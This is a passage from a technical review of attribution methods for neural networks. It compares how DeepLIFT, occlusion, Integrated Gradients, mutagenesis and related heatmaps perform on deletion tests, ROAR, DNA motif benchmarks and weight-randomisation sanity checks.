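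Schlegel and Hänsch used squares 8, 32 and 128 pixels wide, with and without overlap. Without overlap, an image of 512 by 512 pixels needs 4,096 of the smallest squares but only 16 of the largest. The larger squares had higher scores because they removed more of the picture, but they often covered both a narrow river and its banks, which then shared a single score. Irregular segments that followed the outlines in the image reduced this mixing. They also cite a 2025 study by Pihlgren and Främling, in which how the image was divided could affect explanations more than how the scores were computed.

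Changing the fill had a larger effect on what the maps appeared to show:

| Fill | What the patch then looks like | Typical map |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest value in the image channel | Very dark, like water | Mostly positive scores, higher on background than on water |
| Mean of the background class | Uniform dry land | Scores for water positive in some scenes and negative in others |
| Random constant based on the surroundings | Usually dry land | Similar to the background mean, but more varied |
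| Patch from another image | Usually dry land | Similar to the background mean, with more contrast |
| The same pixels, shuffled | Same values without structure | High scores along the water's edge |

For scenes with narrow rivers, filling with the background mean gave water negative scores, as if it hindered the network, while shuffling the pixels gave mostly positive scores. The sign could also change between scenes when the fill stayed the same. With the background mean, water's scores were negative in the images with the most water but positive in another group with large rivers.

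Schlegel and Hänsch then removed regions in the order given by each map and tracked how well the predicted water matched the hand-drawn labels. They scored each map by the area under the resulting curve, which is low when the match deteriorates quickly. Maps made with the lowest-value fill typically scored above 0.7, so the regions they ranked highest were not the ones the network needed most. Maps made with shuffling scored about 0.7 in two groups of scenes and 0.3 in the other three. The background mean did well in two groups and poorly in three.

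No fill was best throughout, and even the low values for shuffling may be misleading. Shuffling mixes small patches of water with land, so water can rank highly because its edges were destroyed. The test included only 44 images and one network, and Schlegel and Hänsch identified the groups by eye from a two-dimensional plot. The test shows that the fill can reverse what a map appears to show, but not how often that happens in other applications.

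### Is the choice arbitrary?

Ancona and colleagues call zero a "reasonable, although arbitrary" choice. They reason that an all-zero input is roughly neutral because it often gives an output near zero. But in the four-pixel example, black, white and grey were all neutral in this sense and still gave three different maps.

Schlegel and Hänsch describe a 2023 study of climate models by Mamalakis and colleagues, who argue that the reference should match the scientific question and show that different references can reveal different aspects of what a network has learned. The flood maps partly support this view. Filling an area with the lowest value roughly tests what would happen if it were open water, while filling it with the background mean roughly tests what would happen if it were dry land, so the two results can have opposite signs without contradicting each other.

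This defence works best when the user can name a realistic alternative, such as an average day's weather or a shuffled DNA sequence. It works less well for photographs, since few people want to compare a picture of a whale with a black rectangle. It also doesn't cover side effects of the fill value. Schlegel and Hänsch think the lowest value acted partly as an outlier because it was too extreme to resemble real water. If so, the scores can't be used to answer the question about open water either.

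For DeepLIFT and occlusion, a feature must differ from its reference or fill value for a score of 0 to be evidence that the network ignored it. Checking whether the network ignored the black parts of the whale therefore requires repeating the analysis with a reference or fill color other than black.

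## Tests that remove the features a map ranks highest

Both Sturmfels and colleagues and the flood-map study used deletion tests to judge maps. In a deletion test, the tester replaces features with a fill value, starting with the one the map ranks highest, and runs the network after every step. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly. An insertion test starts with a blank or blurred input and restores the features in the same order, so a good ranking should make the output rise quickly. The usual summary is the area under the resulting curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

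The saturation network with a third input added shows how such a test can turn out:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂) + 0.4·i₃

At (1, 1, 1) the output is 1.4. Occlusion gives scores of (0, 0, 0.4), because removing either i₁ or i₂ has no effect while the other remains. DeepLIFT with a zero reference gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.4), so it ranks i₃ last, whereas occlusion ranks it first.

| Features removed | Output, occlusion's order | Output, DeepLIFT's order |
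|---|---|---|
| none | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| one | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| two | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| three | 0 | 0 |

Occlusion's ranking looks better after one removal, but DeepLIFT's looks better after two. The mean output over these two steps is 1.0 for occlusion and 0.9 for DeepLIFT, so DeepLIFT is slightly better on area.

### Turning one digit into another

Shrikumar and colleagues used a deletion test to compare DeepLIFT with other backpropagation methods. They trained a convolutional network to classify handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy, then tried to turn one digit into another by erasing pixels. To turn an 8 into a 3, for example, they subtracted each pixel's score for "3" from its score for "8" and erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 of the 784 (20%). For 1,000 images, they measured how far this moved the log-odds, here the difference between the two logits, towards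 the new digit.

The test subtracts one class's score from the other's, which cancels the mean over classes, so the result is the same whether or not the user has adjusted for the softmax. It also turns erased strokes into ordinary black background, so the altered picture can still look like a digit.

DeepLIFT with RevealCancel did best, and using Rescale instead of RevealCancel on various layers made its results worse. Integrated Gradients did about as well as gradient × input, and using ten steps along its path instead of five made little difference. Integrated Gradients avoids the saturation and threshold errors that affect gradient × input, so their similar results suggest that these errors were rare in this network.

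Guided backpropagation did poorly, perhaps because it discards negative gradients, as Shrikumar and colleagues suggest.

This is good evidence that RevealCancel works better than Rescale on digits, since only the rule changed. It is weaker evidence for DeepLIFT in general, because the method's inventors ran the test on a single network and didn't include occlusion.

### Predicting what a removal will do

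Ancona and colleagues set the pixels of one handwritten zero to zero one at a time, in the order ranked by occlusion and then in the order ranked by Integrated Gradients. Occlusion's order changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the order from Integrated Gradients had the larger effect, a crossing like the one in the three-input example. They suggest that many pixels in the middle of the digit affected the output together, although none had much effect alone.

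A single digit is weak evidence, so they also measured how closely each method satisfies Sensitivity-n. A method satisfies it if the scores of any n features add up to the fall in output when all n are removed. For each input and each n, they drew 100 random sets of n features and calculated the correlation between the summed scores and the changes in output. They varied n from 1 to about 80% of the features and averaged the results over about 1,000 inputs per dataset. The datasets were handwritten digits, small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, ImageNet photographs and IMDB film reviews.

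An occlusion score exactly matches the effect of removing a single feature, because that is how it is computed. In every experiment, the correlation between the summed scores and the actual change in output fell steadily as more features were removed together. Ancona and colleagues recommend occlusion for finding the few most important features, and Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT for capturing the joint effect of many.

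DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule usually had almost the same correlations as Integrated Gradients, which takes many more passes through the network. The exception was an LSTM, a text network whose gates multiply activations, and Ancona and colleagues advise against using this version of DeepLIFT on such networks. A shallow network for the same film reviews behaved almost linearly, and all the methods did equally well on it. On ImageNet, the gradient-based methods, including DeepLIFT, often got the sign of the effect wrong.

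A map can get a high correlation even if its scores are the wrong size. For S = x₁² + x₂², gradient × input doubles every contribution, yet its correlation for single features is perfect. The random sets also rarely consist of the top-ranked features, so the test assesses the whole map rather than the bright spots a reader notices. Ancona and colleagues left out saliency maps because absolute values can't show whether removing a feature will raise or lower the output. They also left out RevealCancel.

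### Unfamiliar pictures and occlusion's head start

A photograph with thousands of blanked-out pixels is unlike anything in the training data, and a network may fail on it for that reason alone. To measure this effect, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant value. The accuracy of a network trained on ordinary photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained the same architecture from scratch on the altered photographs, it reached 63.53%. Lost information therefore explains only about 13 points of the fall, and the rest came from the network's unfamiliarity with the altered pictures.

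This matters because unfamiliarity can affect some methods' scores more than others. Different rankings lead to different patterns of removed pixels, and a method can score better because its pattern is more disruptive, even if it hasn't identified more important pixels.

Another objection is that deletion tests favour occlusion because they repeat its operation. If the test uses the same fill value, no ranking can beat occlusion's first choice, so its perfect correlation for single features is not evidence in its favour. This advantage isn't guaranteed once the test removes a second feature, as the three-input network showed. Occlusion's decline on larger sets is stronger evidence against it because the test uses its own operation.

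DeepLIFT can benefit in a similar way when the fill value equals its reference. The digit experiment erased pixels by setting them to their values in DeepLIFT's reference. But Integrated Gradients used the same reference, and gradient × input implicitly does too, so this can't explain why DeepLIFT beat them.

### Retraining after the removal

Hooker and colleagues' answer to the problem of unfamiliar pictures is ROAR, short for RemOve And Retrain. It works as follows:

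1. Compute a map for every picture in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the highest-ranked share of each picture's pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures. The lower the accuracy, the better the map.

The researchers tested 18 variants of attribution methods on three collections of photographs, removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels. They trained five networks for each combination, or 1,350 in total.

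Gradients, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine maps from noisy copies of a picture, did much better. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared maps, and VarGrad takes the variance across the maps. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a single map.

Hooker and colleagues didn't test DeepLIFT or occlusion, and they caution that their result for Integrated Gradients shouldn't be assumed to hold for other attribution methods. The closest evidence comes from *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), which ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 and included DeepSHAP, the version of DeepLIFT that averages over references. Accuracy didn't fall until the 70% of pixels that DeepSHAP ranked highest were removed, and the same was true for Integrated Gradients and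 guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM did much better, and slightly outperformed InputIBA, the method the paper promotes. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), which also promotes its own method, likewise found that Integrated Gradients did poorly on CIFAR-10 and Grad-CAM did well.

### Does ROAR still test the original network?

Retraining creates a different network, and Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network as well. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been uninformative, or other pixels may carry the same information.

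Because of the second possibility, a correct map can fail ROAR. Suppose a network recognises horses only by a watermark that appears on every horse photograph. A correct map highlights the watermark. When the watermark is removed and a new network is trained, it learns to recognise the horses themselves, so accuracy stays high and the map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues recommend removing pixels in stages and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy once all the redundant features have gone. That would reveal the redundancy, but not which of the redundant features the original network had used.

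Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration on artificial data has the same difficulty. They generated examples with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label, and fitted a linear model. They then removed features in the worst order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it held until they began removing the informative features. They concluded that only ROAR, the test with retraining, showed that the ranking was bad.

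But the formula for their data adds shared noise to all 16 features, typically about ten times as strong as the signal. A linear model can use the 12 uninformative features to cancel that noise, just as x₁ − x₂ recovered a signal by subtracting a reading of pure interference. Removing those 12 features harms the original model, which relies on them, but a retrained model can cancel the noise using the remaining four. The test without retraining therefore correctly identified the features the model used, while ROAR identified the ones that contained the information. Because a heatmap is supposed to explain the model, this example supports retraining less clearly than Hooker and colleagues claim.

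### A bias towards blurry maps

Grad-CAM's success may be partly due to the shape of its maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing parts of bird photographs at random, without using any information about a network. One removed scattered pixels, and the other removed a single rectangle of the same total area. With half the picture removed, retrained networks reached 71% accuracy for scattered pixels and 28% for the rectangle. With 90% removed, they reached 62% and 5%. Neighbouring pixels are similar, so the pixels left after scattered removal preserve much of the picture, whereas a rectangle can hide the whole bird.

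Song and colleagues then blurred the maps of several attribution methods before running ROAR. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network. Yet one kind of blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another improved it in 74. On ROAD, a variant designed to reduce bias in removal tests, the same two blurs improved the score in 78 and 76 comparisons. The 81 comparisons covered three datasets, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal. Many of the differences were small, and the results for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already blurry, were inconclusive.

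A better score after blurring is sometimes deserved. If a map consists of true importance plus random speckle, averaging neighbouring values can bring it closer to the truth without adding information. The random rectangles' scores are harder to defend, because the rectangles contain no information about the network.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* found the same pattern, with its maps doing about as well as Grad-CAM's after smoothing. Since DeepLIFT scores individual pixels, part of the gap between DeepSHAP and Grad-CAM under ROAR may come from the shape of the maps. None of these studies tested how much blurring DeepSHAP's maps would narrow the gap.

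### Ten measures on twelve tasks

Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the network used, and tests of it often conflict. Sarpong and Commey cite evaluations that used the same benchmarks but disagreed about which method was most faithful. Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, combined ten removal-based measures to compare methods on photographs, retinal scans, film reviews, news articles and two tables of data. Their own method, which trains a second network to produce the explanations, came first overall. This is unsurprising, because part of its training directly rewards maps that predict the effects of removals. They had less reason to favor any of the older methods over the others.

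The table gives each method's average rank over the ten measures, where lower is better. Guo and colleagues ranked 15 methods on the image tasks and nine on the others.

| Task | Network | DeepLIFT | Saliency map | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans | DeiT | 5.8 | 13.2 | 8.5 |
| Retinal scans | EfficientNet | 7.8 | 11.0 | 6.5 |
| Retinal scans | ResNet | 8.1 | 12.8 | 8.4 |
| ImageNet | DeiT | 7.0 | 10.7 | 8.9 |
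| ImageNet | EfficientNet | 6.9 | 11.1 | 9.6 |
| ImageNet | ResNet | 8.4 | 10.6 | 10.9 |
| Film reviews | LSTM | 6.1 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Film reviews | Transformer | 6.4 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| News articles | LSTM | 7.9 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| News articles | Transformer | 5.9 | 5.8 | 2.7 |
| Health survey | Dense layers | 4.4 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Wholesale customers | Dense layers | 2.3 | 4.9 | 5.9 |

DeepLIFT ranked ahead of saliency maps on all six image tasks and ahead of occlusion on five, but it ranked behind both on every text task. The tests used Captum's implementation, so these results are for the Rescale rule with a zero reference.

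Occlusion's settings may explain part of the contrast. For images, Guo and colleagues used a window 50 pixels wide, which gives a coarse map. For text, they removed one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which is much more like what the deletion test does. On film reviews with the transformer, occlusion had the best deletion score (lower is better) at 0.210, compared with 0.363 for saliency maps and 0.599 for DeepLIFT. The insertion scores (higher is better) were much closer, at 0.800 for DeepLIFT, 0.770 for saliency maps and 0.760 for occlusion.

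The two tests also conflict on images, so a researcher could report either method as better by choosing the test. With ResNet on ImageNet, saliency maps had a better deletion score than DeepLIFT (0.115 against 0.232) but a much worse insertion score (0.365 against 0.526). One possible reason is that saliency maps rank scattered spots highly. Blanking these out may quickly make a photograph unlike those the network was trained on, but restoring them to a blank picture doesn't produce a recognisable object.

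Averaging ten measures doesn't fully solve this problem, because four of them remove features from the highest-ranked down and differ mainly in how they summarise the result. The average therefore gives deletion far more weight than insertion, which counts once. Ranks also don't show how large the differences are. On the health survey, all eight older methods had the same deletion score, 0.875, and most of their other scores differed by about 0.01 or less.

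Some of the detailed results look wrong. The scores for ImageNet with DeiT are identical to those for retinal scans with EfficientNet, and the average ranks printed with them don't match the summary. On both news tasks, saliency maps and Integrated Gradients have the same scores to three decimals on at least eight of the ten measures, which suggests a mix-up because the two methods are defined so differently. The film reviews are therefore better evidence than the news articles that saliency maps beat DeepLIFT on text. The gap is also smaller on the film reviews, where DeepLIFT is less than one rank behind on both networks.

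## Tests on DNA models, where part of the answer is known

Removal tests conflict partly because nobody knows which pixels or words a network needed. Tests on DNA partly avoid this problem because biologists know many of the motifs, the short patterns of letters that proteins called transcription factors bind to when they control genes. Researchers can plant known motifs in random sequences, train a network to detect them, and check whether a heatmap highlights the planted letters. With real DNA, they can change the highlighted letters in a laboratory and measure the effect.

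These possibilities helped make genomics the main field where DeepLIFT is used. Another reason is that the map itself can be the scientific result, since biologists often train such networks to find out which letters control a gene. A single DNA letter also usually matters more than a single pixel in a photograph, because it can decide whether a protein binds.

### Mutagenesis as occlusion for DNA

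DNA has no blank letter equivalent to the grey square in an occlusion map, so in-silico mutagenesis replaces a letter with each of the other three in turn. Prakash and colleagues score the original letter by averaging the three changes in the logit and reversing the sign. For example, if a sequence with an A at some position has a logit of 4, and putting C, G or T there gives 2.5, 3 or 3.5, the average change is −1 and the A gets a score of 1.

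Every altered sequence is still a possible piece of DNA, so the fill value is less of a problem than in photographs. However, *Visualizing complex feature interactions and feature sharing in genomic deep neural networks* points out that testing combinations of changes, which would reveal interactions, soon becomes impractical. A 200-letter sequence has 600 possible single substitutions and 179,100 double ones.

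### The GATA1–TAL1 simulation

The 2016 DeepLIFT preprint included a small test on artificial DNA. A network learned to distinguish sequences containing both GATA and CAGATG from sequences containing only one of them. In the preprint's example, DeepLIFT gave large scores to both patterns, while gradient × input missed GATA.

Shrikumar and colleagues ran a more thorough simulation in 2017. They generated random sequences of 200 letters and inserted up to three binding sites for each of two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. They drew the sites from statistical models of the real motifs, so the copies varied. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1, and a quarter neither.

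One network learned three yes-or-no tasks: whether a sequence contained GATA1, whether it contained TAL1, and whether it contained both. The network had two convolutional layers, a layer that averaged each feature map over all positions, and a dense layer. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients used the average letter frequencies as their reference. For a fair comparison, gradient × input and guided backpropagation × input also multiplied by the input's difference from this reference.

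In each test sequence, the researchers found the five stretches that most resembled each motif and added up the scores of their letters. They measured resemblance by log-odds, which compare how probable a stretch is as a copy of the motif with how probable it is as background. They wanted the scores to have five properties:

1. TAL1 sites score high on the TAL1 task.
2. TAL1 sites score low on the GATA1 task.
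3. Closer matches to the motif score higher.
4. On the task that requires both motifs, both kinds of site score high.
5. On that task, sites score higher in sequences with both motifs than in sequences with only one.

The first three apply to GATA1 sites too, with the tasks swapped. The table lists the shortcomings that Shrikumar and colleagues found.

| Method | Shortcomings |
|---|---|
| Gradient × input | Scores jump at a log-odds of about 7 and then barely distinguish good matches from better ones; occasionally misses TAL1 when the task requires both |
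| Guided backpropagation × input | Same jump; credits TAL1 on the GATA1 task; doesn't score sites higher when both motifs are present |
| Integrated Gradients | Occasionally misses TAL1 when the task requires both |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale everywhere | Occasionally misses TAL1 when the task requires both |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel everywhere | More noise |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel on the dense layer and Rescale on the convolutional layers | None of the above |

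The jump is an example of the threshold problem in a trained network. "Misses" are strong TAL1 sites whose total score was zero or less on the task requiring both motifs, in sequences that contained both.

The minimum network suggests why this happened. When two inputs are both necessary, Rescale and Integrated Gradients can give all the credit to the smaller one, so TAL1 may get nothing if the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence for the other motif. The DNA model combines the evidence for the two motifs in its dense layer, and using RevealCancel there eliminated the misses.

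On the convolutional layers, RevealCancel assigned relevance to patterns that resembled a motif by chance. One example sequence contained CAGTTG, which differs by one letter from the core of the TAL1 motif, CAGATG. With the letter frequencies in this simulation, more than half of random 200-letter sequences contain CAGATG or a pattern one letter away from it. Rescale gives these near matches no relevance as long as the neuron stays off. Shrikumar and colleagues think this is why the mixed setting was less noisy.

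RevealCancel's scores also fell into tiers, because the method divides the credit for a motif's presence among its copies. A good TAL1 site can therefore score low when the sequence contains two others.

The simulation closely matches what DeepLIFT was designed to do, since the task requiring both motifs resembles the DeepLIFT paper's example of a network that outputs the smaller of two inputs. Real gene regulation is also more complicated than two motifs that can appear anywhere in a sequence.

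### Simulations closer to real DNA

In cells, transcription factors often bind together, and a motif may matter near the centre of a control region but not at its edge. Prakash and colleagues preserved these patterns by building artificial sequences from real ones. They took 400-letter stretches that were accessible to proteins in one of five human cell lines, and stretches that were accessible only in other cells. They used software to find the motifs in both groups, shuffled the sequences while keeping the frequencies of neighbouring letter pairs, and then put the motifs back in their original positions.

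Both groups contained motifs, so a network couldn't classify a sequence just by finding one. The backgrounds for both groups came from shuffled accessible sequences, so it couldn't rely on differences in overall letter composition either.

Prakash and colleagues compared 19 variants of attribution methods, using two convolutional networks and a simpler type of model for each cell line. They ranked the letters of each sequence by the absolute value of their scores and measured how well the ranking separated motif letters from the rest. DeepLIFT usually did best and mutagenesis second best. Two of the three researchers had invented DeepLIFT, but not every result favoured their earlier work. Using RevealCancel on the dense layers helped slightly with one network and hardly at all with the other.

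The choice of reference affected the results more than the choice of rule. Averaging over shuffled copies of the sequence consistently worked better than using a fixed reference, and the gains tapered off after about 20 copies. People whose software offers only Rescale can still benefit from this, since shuffled references are easy to supply.

Integrated Gradients sometimes did worse than gradient × input, although it avoids saturation. Using 20 steps along the path instead of 10 made almost no difference. Prakash and colleagues suspect that the path itself causes the problem. The midpoint between an A and a G is an input that is half of each, and the network was never trained on such inputs. They found that the logit sometimes moved away from its final value along the path before reaching it.

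Grad-CAM's performance depended strongly on the choice of simulation. A variant of it had done well in an earlier study by Zheng and colleagues, whose network only had to find TAL1 sites in random DNA. The core of the TAL1 motif is six letters long, so a single first-layer filter could recognise it. The same variant did relatively poorly in the new simulation, especially on the network with short filters. Grad-CAM gives a feature map the same weight at every position, but in the new simulation a pattern's importance depended on its position and surroundings.

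### Why mutagenesis came second

Mutagenesis measures the network's response directly, so its second place is surprising. Prakash and colleagues offer two explanations. Changing one letter may not break a motif, in which case mutagenesis underrates letters that the network uses. Alternatively, some of the reinserted motifs may have no effect in their surroundings, in which case their low mutagenesis scores would be correct and the benchmark would be wrongly counting them as errors.

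Changing several neighbouring letters together could help distinguish the two explanations. If single changes are too weak, larger ones should raise the scores of the missed motifs, but if the network doesn't use those motifs, larger changes should make no difference.

The second explanation points to a general limit of such tests. The network may have learned only part of the motifs planted in the data, or something else. These networks had areas under the ROC curve of 0.77 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best maps came from the more accurate type of network, perhaps because it had learned more of the motifs. A method could also do well by highlighting motifs that had no effect on the output, because the benchmark rewards any method that highlights motifs.

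Motifs can also appear by accident. The four letters GATA occur in about half of all random 200-letter sequences, so a sequence labeled as lacking the motif may well contain it. In the 2016 test, most of the network's mistakes came from these accidental motifs. After shuffling their sequences, Prakash and colleagues searched them again for any new motifs.

Mutagenesis also takes far more computation. A 400-letter sequence needs 1,200 runs, one for each substitution, so the 10,000 sequences that Prakash and colleagues evaluated per cell line required 12 million runs for each network. DeepLIFT with 20 shuffled references needs 20 backward passes per sequence, plus the forward runs on the input and references. The difference in running time depends on the software, since faster implementations of mutagenesis exist.

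### Slopes that no real sequence can test

Gradient scores for DNA have another source of error. The four numbers that encode a letter always add up to 1, so training doesn't constrain how the output changes when all four rise together, and the network's slope in that direction is arbitrary. Suppose the slopes for A, C, G and T at some position are all 3. These slopes predict that replacing the letter there would not change the output, but gradient × input still gives the letter a score of 3.

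*Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* (Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo, 2023) proposes correcting this by subtracting the mean of the four slopes from each of them. In the example, all four slopes become zero. Slopes of 5, 3, 3 and 3 would become 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, which still predict a fall of 2 if any other letter replaces the A. The 2016 DeepLIFT preprint centres first-layer weights in the same way, but this correction needs only the computed slopes.

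Majdandzic and colleagues tested the correction on artificial sequences, training four kinds of convolutional network 50 times each to recognise certain combinations of motifs. The correction consistently brought the maps closer to the planted motifs for plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and Expected Gradients. At 20–40% of positions, the uncorrected gradient pointed more than 30° away from the directions that real changes of letter can take. They caution that the correction removes only the noise this causes, and that its effect on an individual map can be small.

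Mutagenesis doesn't need the correction because it runs the network only on real sequences. DeepLIFT wasn't part of the test, but its formula shows when it has the same problem. For each of the four letters at a position, DeepLIFT subtracts the reference from the input and multiplies the difference by a multiplier. The position's score is the sum of the four results. If the reference's four numbers add up to 1, as the input's do, the differences add up to 0, so adding a constant to every multiplier leaves the score unchanged. Average letter frequencies and shuffled sequences meet this condition, but an all-zero reference doesn't.

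### From maps to motifs

A heatmap covers one sequence, but biologists usually want a list of the patterns a network has learned. TF-MoDISco, a program often run after DeepLIFT, collects short stretches with high scores from thousands of sequences, aligns them and groups similar ones into motifs. For each motif, it averages the contribution of every letter at every position. Random speckle matters less here than in a single map because it is unlikely to form the same pattern repeatedly.

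Researchers can then search the genome for these motifs. *Interpreting regulatory mechanisms of Hippo signaling through a deep learning sequence model* counts a stretch of DNA as an instance of a motif only if its contribution scores resemble the motif's average pattern and its total contribution is large enough. This excludes sequences that look like the motif but had little influence on the prediction.

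BPNet is a convolutional network that predicts, letter by letter, where transcription factors bind. Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021), in *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, trained it on four proteins in mouse stem cells and used DeepLIFT and TF-MoDISco to extract its motifs. One of the proteins, Nanog, tended to bind at sites about 10.5 letters apart, roughly one turn of the DNA helix. The analysis also suggested that cooperation between proteins is often one-way, with one protein's motif helping another protein bind but not the reverse.

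Avsec and colleagues confirmed this directional cooperation by using CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, to change individual letters in the motifs. This is stronger evidence than recovering motifs that were already known. But it supports the whole analysis, including the network and its predictions, so it doesn't show that DeepLIFT worked better than another attribution method would have.

Another comparison used a reporter assay, which measures how strongly many short pieces of DNA activate a gene. *Deciphering regulatory DNA sequences and noncoding genetic variants using neural network models* compared DeepLIFT scores with letter-by-letter scores that an earlier study had calculated from the assay. Across about 328,000 motif matches, the correlation was 0.43. At least one method found a significant score for 51,730 matches, and both did for 10,556 of them, about four times as many as expected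 by chance. The agreement is encouraging, but it is not an independent check because both sets of scores came from the same data.

*JASPAR 2026*, the latest edition of a standard reference database of binding motifs, includes a collection made by training a separate BPNet model on each of many human datasets and applying DeepLIFT and TF-MoDISco. The collection covers 240 transcription factors, and its curators required support from test-tube experiments before accepting a motif.

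### A network that had learned an enzyme's habits

Maps of real data sometimes highlight letters that match no known motif. The map may be wrong, but in one well-documented case the highlighting reflected a fault in what the network had learned.

In *ChromBPNet*, Pampari, Shcherbina and colleagues (2025) studied networks that predict which parts of the genome are accessible to proteins. Researchers measure accessibility with an enzyme that cuts accessible DNA, then count the cuts. The networks predicted both the total number of cuts in a region and their distribution across it. DeepLIFT maps for the total highlighted binding sites of known transcription factors. Maps for the distribution showed much lower relevance at some of those sites and highlighted many unexplained letters.

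TF-MoDISco grouped these letters into motifs, and the most prominent ones resembled the sequences that the enzyme, Tn5, tends to cut. The network had learned this tendency because it affected the measurements. A benchmark that accepted only transcription factor motifs as correct would have given the maps a low score for showing the Tn5 motifs.

Pampari and colleagues then trained a second network on regions outside accessible DNA, where it could learn the enzyme's preferences but not transcription factor binding. In one example region, the second network's map highlighted many of the same unexplained letters and gave no detectable score to a known binding site. This supports the original interpretation, although both maps came from DeepLIFT. In response, they built ChromBPNet, a model that separates the enzyme's preferences from the other patterns in the sequence.

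### AlphaGenome and other recent models

ChromBPNet takes 2,114 letters as input, whereas AlphaGenome, a Google DeepMind model, takes about a million and predicts thousands of measurements. In *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues (2026) explain its predictions mainly with mutagenesis, although Avsec also led the BPNet study. They use mutagenesis to examine how cells splice genetic messages, which DNA is accessible and how active genes are.

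One example concerns the gene for TAL1, the protein from the DeepLIFT simulation. In some patients with leukaemia, a small insertion 7,500 letters away increases the gene's activity. The researchers made maps of the sequence with and without the insertion and compared them with the motif of another protein, Myb, which an earlier study had linked to such mutations.

Mutagenesis suits AlphaGenome because the model's main purpose is to predict the effect of a genetic variant by comparing the outputs for two sequences, and each substitution in the map is such a prediction. The researchers also trained the final version on mutated sequences, so its outputs for them are more likely to be reliable. DeepLIFT would be harder to apply because the model's transformer layers multiply activations together.

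Mutagenesis would take too much computation to run on the whole input, because a million letters have three million possible substitutions. The researchers therefore use it on short stretches, such as a window of 20 letters around a variant, which needs only 60 substitutions per sequence. To link genes to enhancers, the distant stretches of DNA that activate them, they use a gradient-based score instead, probably because one backward pass covers the entire input.

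*A foundational large language model for edible plant genomes* also uses mutagenesis. Its researchers made every substitution in the central 400 letters of 1,000 predicted enhancers, 1.2 million in all, and found that most hardly changed the prediction. ChromBPNet, JASPAR 2026 and the Hippo study instead apply DeepLIFT to smaller convolutional networks. All three use models or software from the group that invented DeepLIFT, and DeepLIFT's rules cover those networks without modification, so accuracy may not be the main reason for this division.

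## Tests that scramble the network's weights

Benchmarks with planted motifs only work when part of the answer is known. Another kind of test, which works on any data, destroys part of what the network has learned by scrambling some of its weights, then computes the map again. If the output changes but the map doesn't, the map can't have been explaining that output.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, then also those of the layer below, and so on down to the input, comparing the new map with the original after each step. Their largest network, the ImageNet classifier Inception v3, took 17 steps.

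Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because scrambling the weights changed their maps. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Adebayo and colleagues didn't test DeepLIFT or occlusion.

For gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, the result depended on whether the comparison included the signs of the values. In their maps of a bird, the bird's shape was still visible after the weights in several blocks were randomized, and the rank correlation between absolute values reflected this similarity to the original maps. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

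A row of four pixels with values (0, 0, 1, 1) shows why. Suppose the slopes are (0.3, −0.8, 0.5, −0.2) before randomisation and (−0.6, 0.1, −0.4, 0.7) afterwards. Gradient × input gives (0, 0, 0.5, −0.2) before and (0, 0, −0.4, 0.7) after. Both nonzero values change sign, but a map of absolute values still highlights the last two pixels. DeepLIFT with a zero reference has the same weakness, because it multiplies by the difference from the reference. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also found that multiplying by the input carries the input's structure into the map. They warn that conclusions from images don't transfer directly to text.

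In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them. Gradient maps changed substantially, but maps from gradient × input and Integrated Gradients still showed the digit clearly enough that an analyst could mistake them for maps of a properly trained network.

### Maps that hardly depend on the class

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, extended the test to DeepLIFT and many other methods that replace the gradient with their own backward rule. They used 200 validation images for each of three networks: VGG-16 and ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet, and a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. They made three measurements:

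- They randomised the weights from the output down and compared the maps using SSIM, an index of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical pictures.
- They left the weights alone but explained a randomly chosen class instead of the correct one.
- They replaced the relevance at a late layer with two sets of random numbers, propagated both back, and measured how closely the results aligned. A cosine similarity of 1 means that the two results point in the same direction, so the layers above can change only the map's overall scale or sign.

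Most of the modified backward rules produced nearly the same map for a random class as for the correct one, with an SSIM very close to 1. Their maps also barely changed when the later layers were randomized. For the other methods, including DeepLIFT, the SSIM between the two classes' maps ranged from 0.4 to 0.8.

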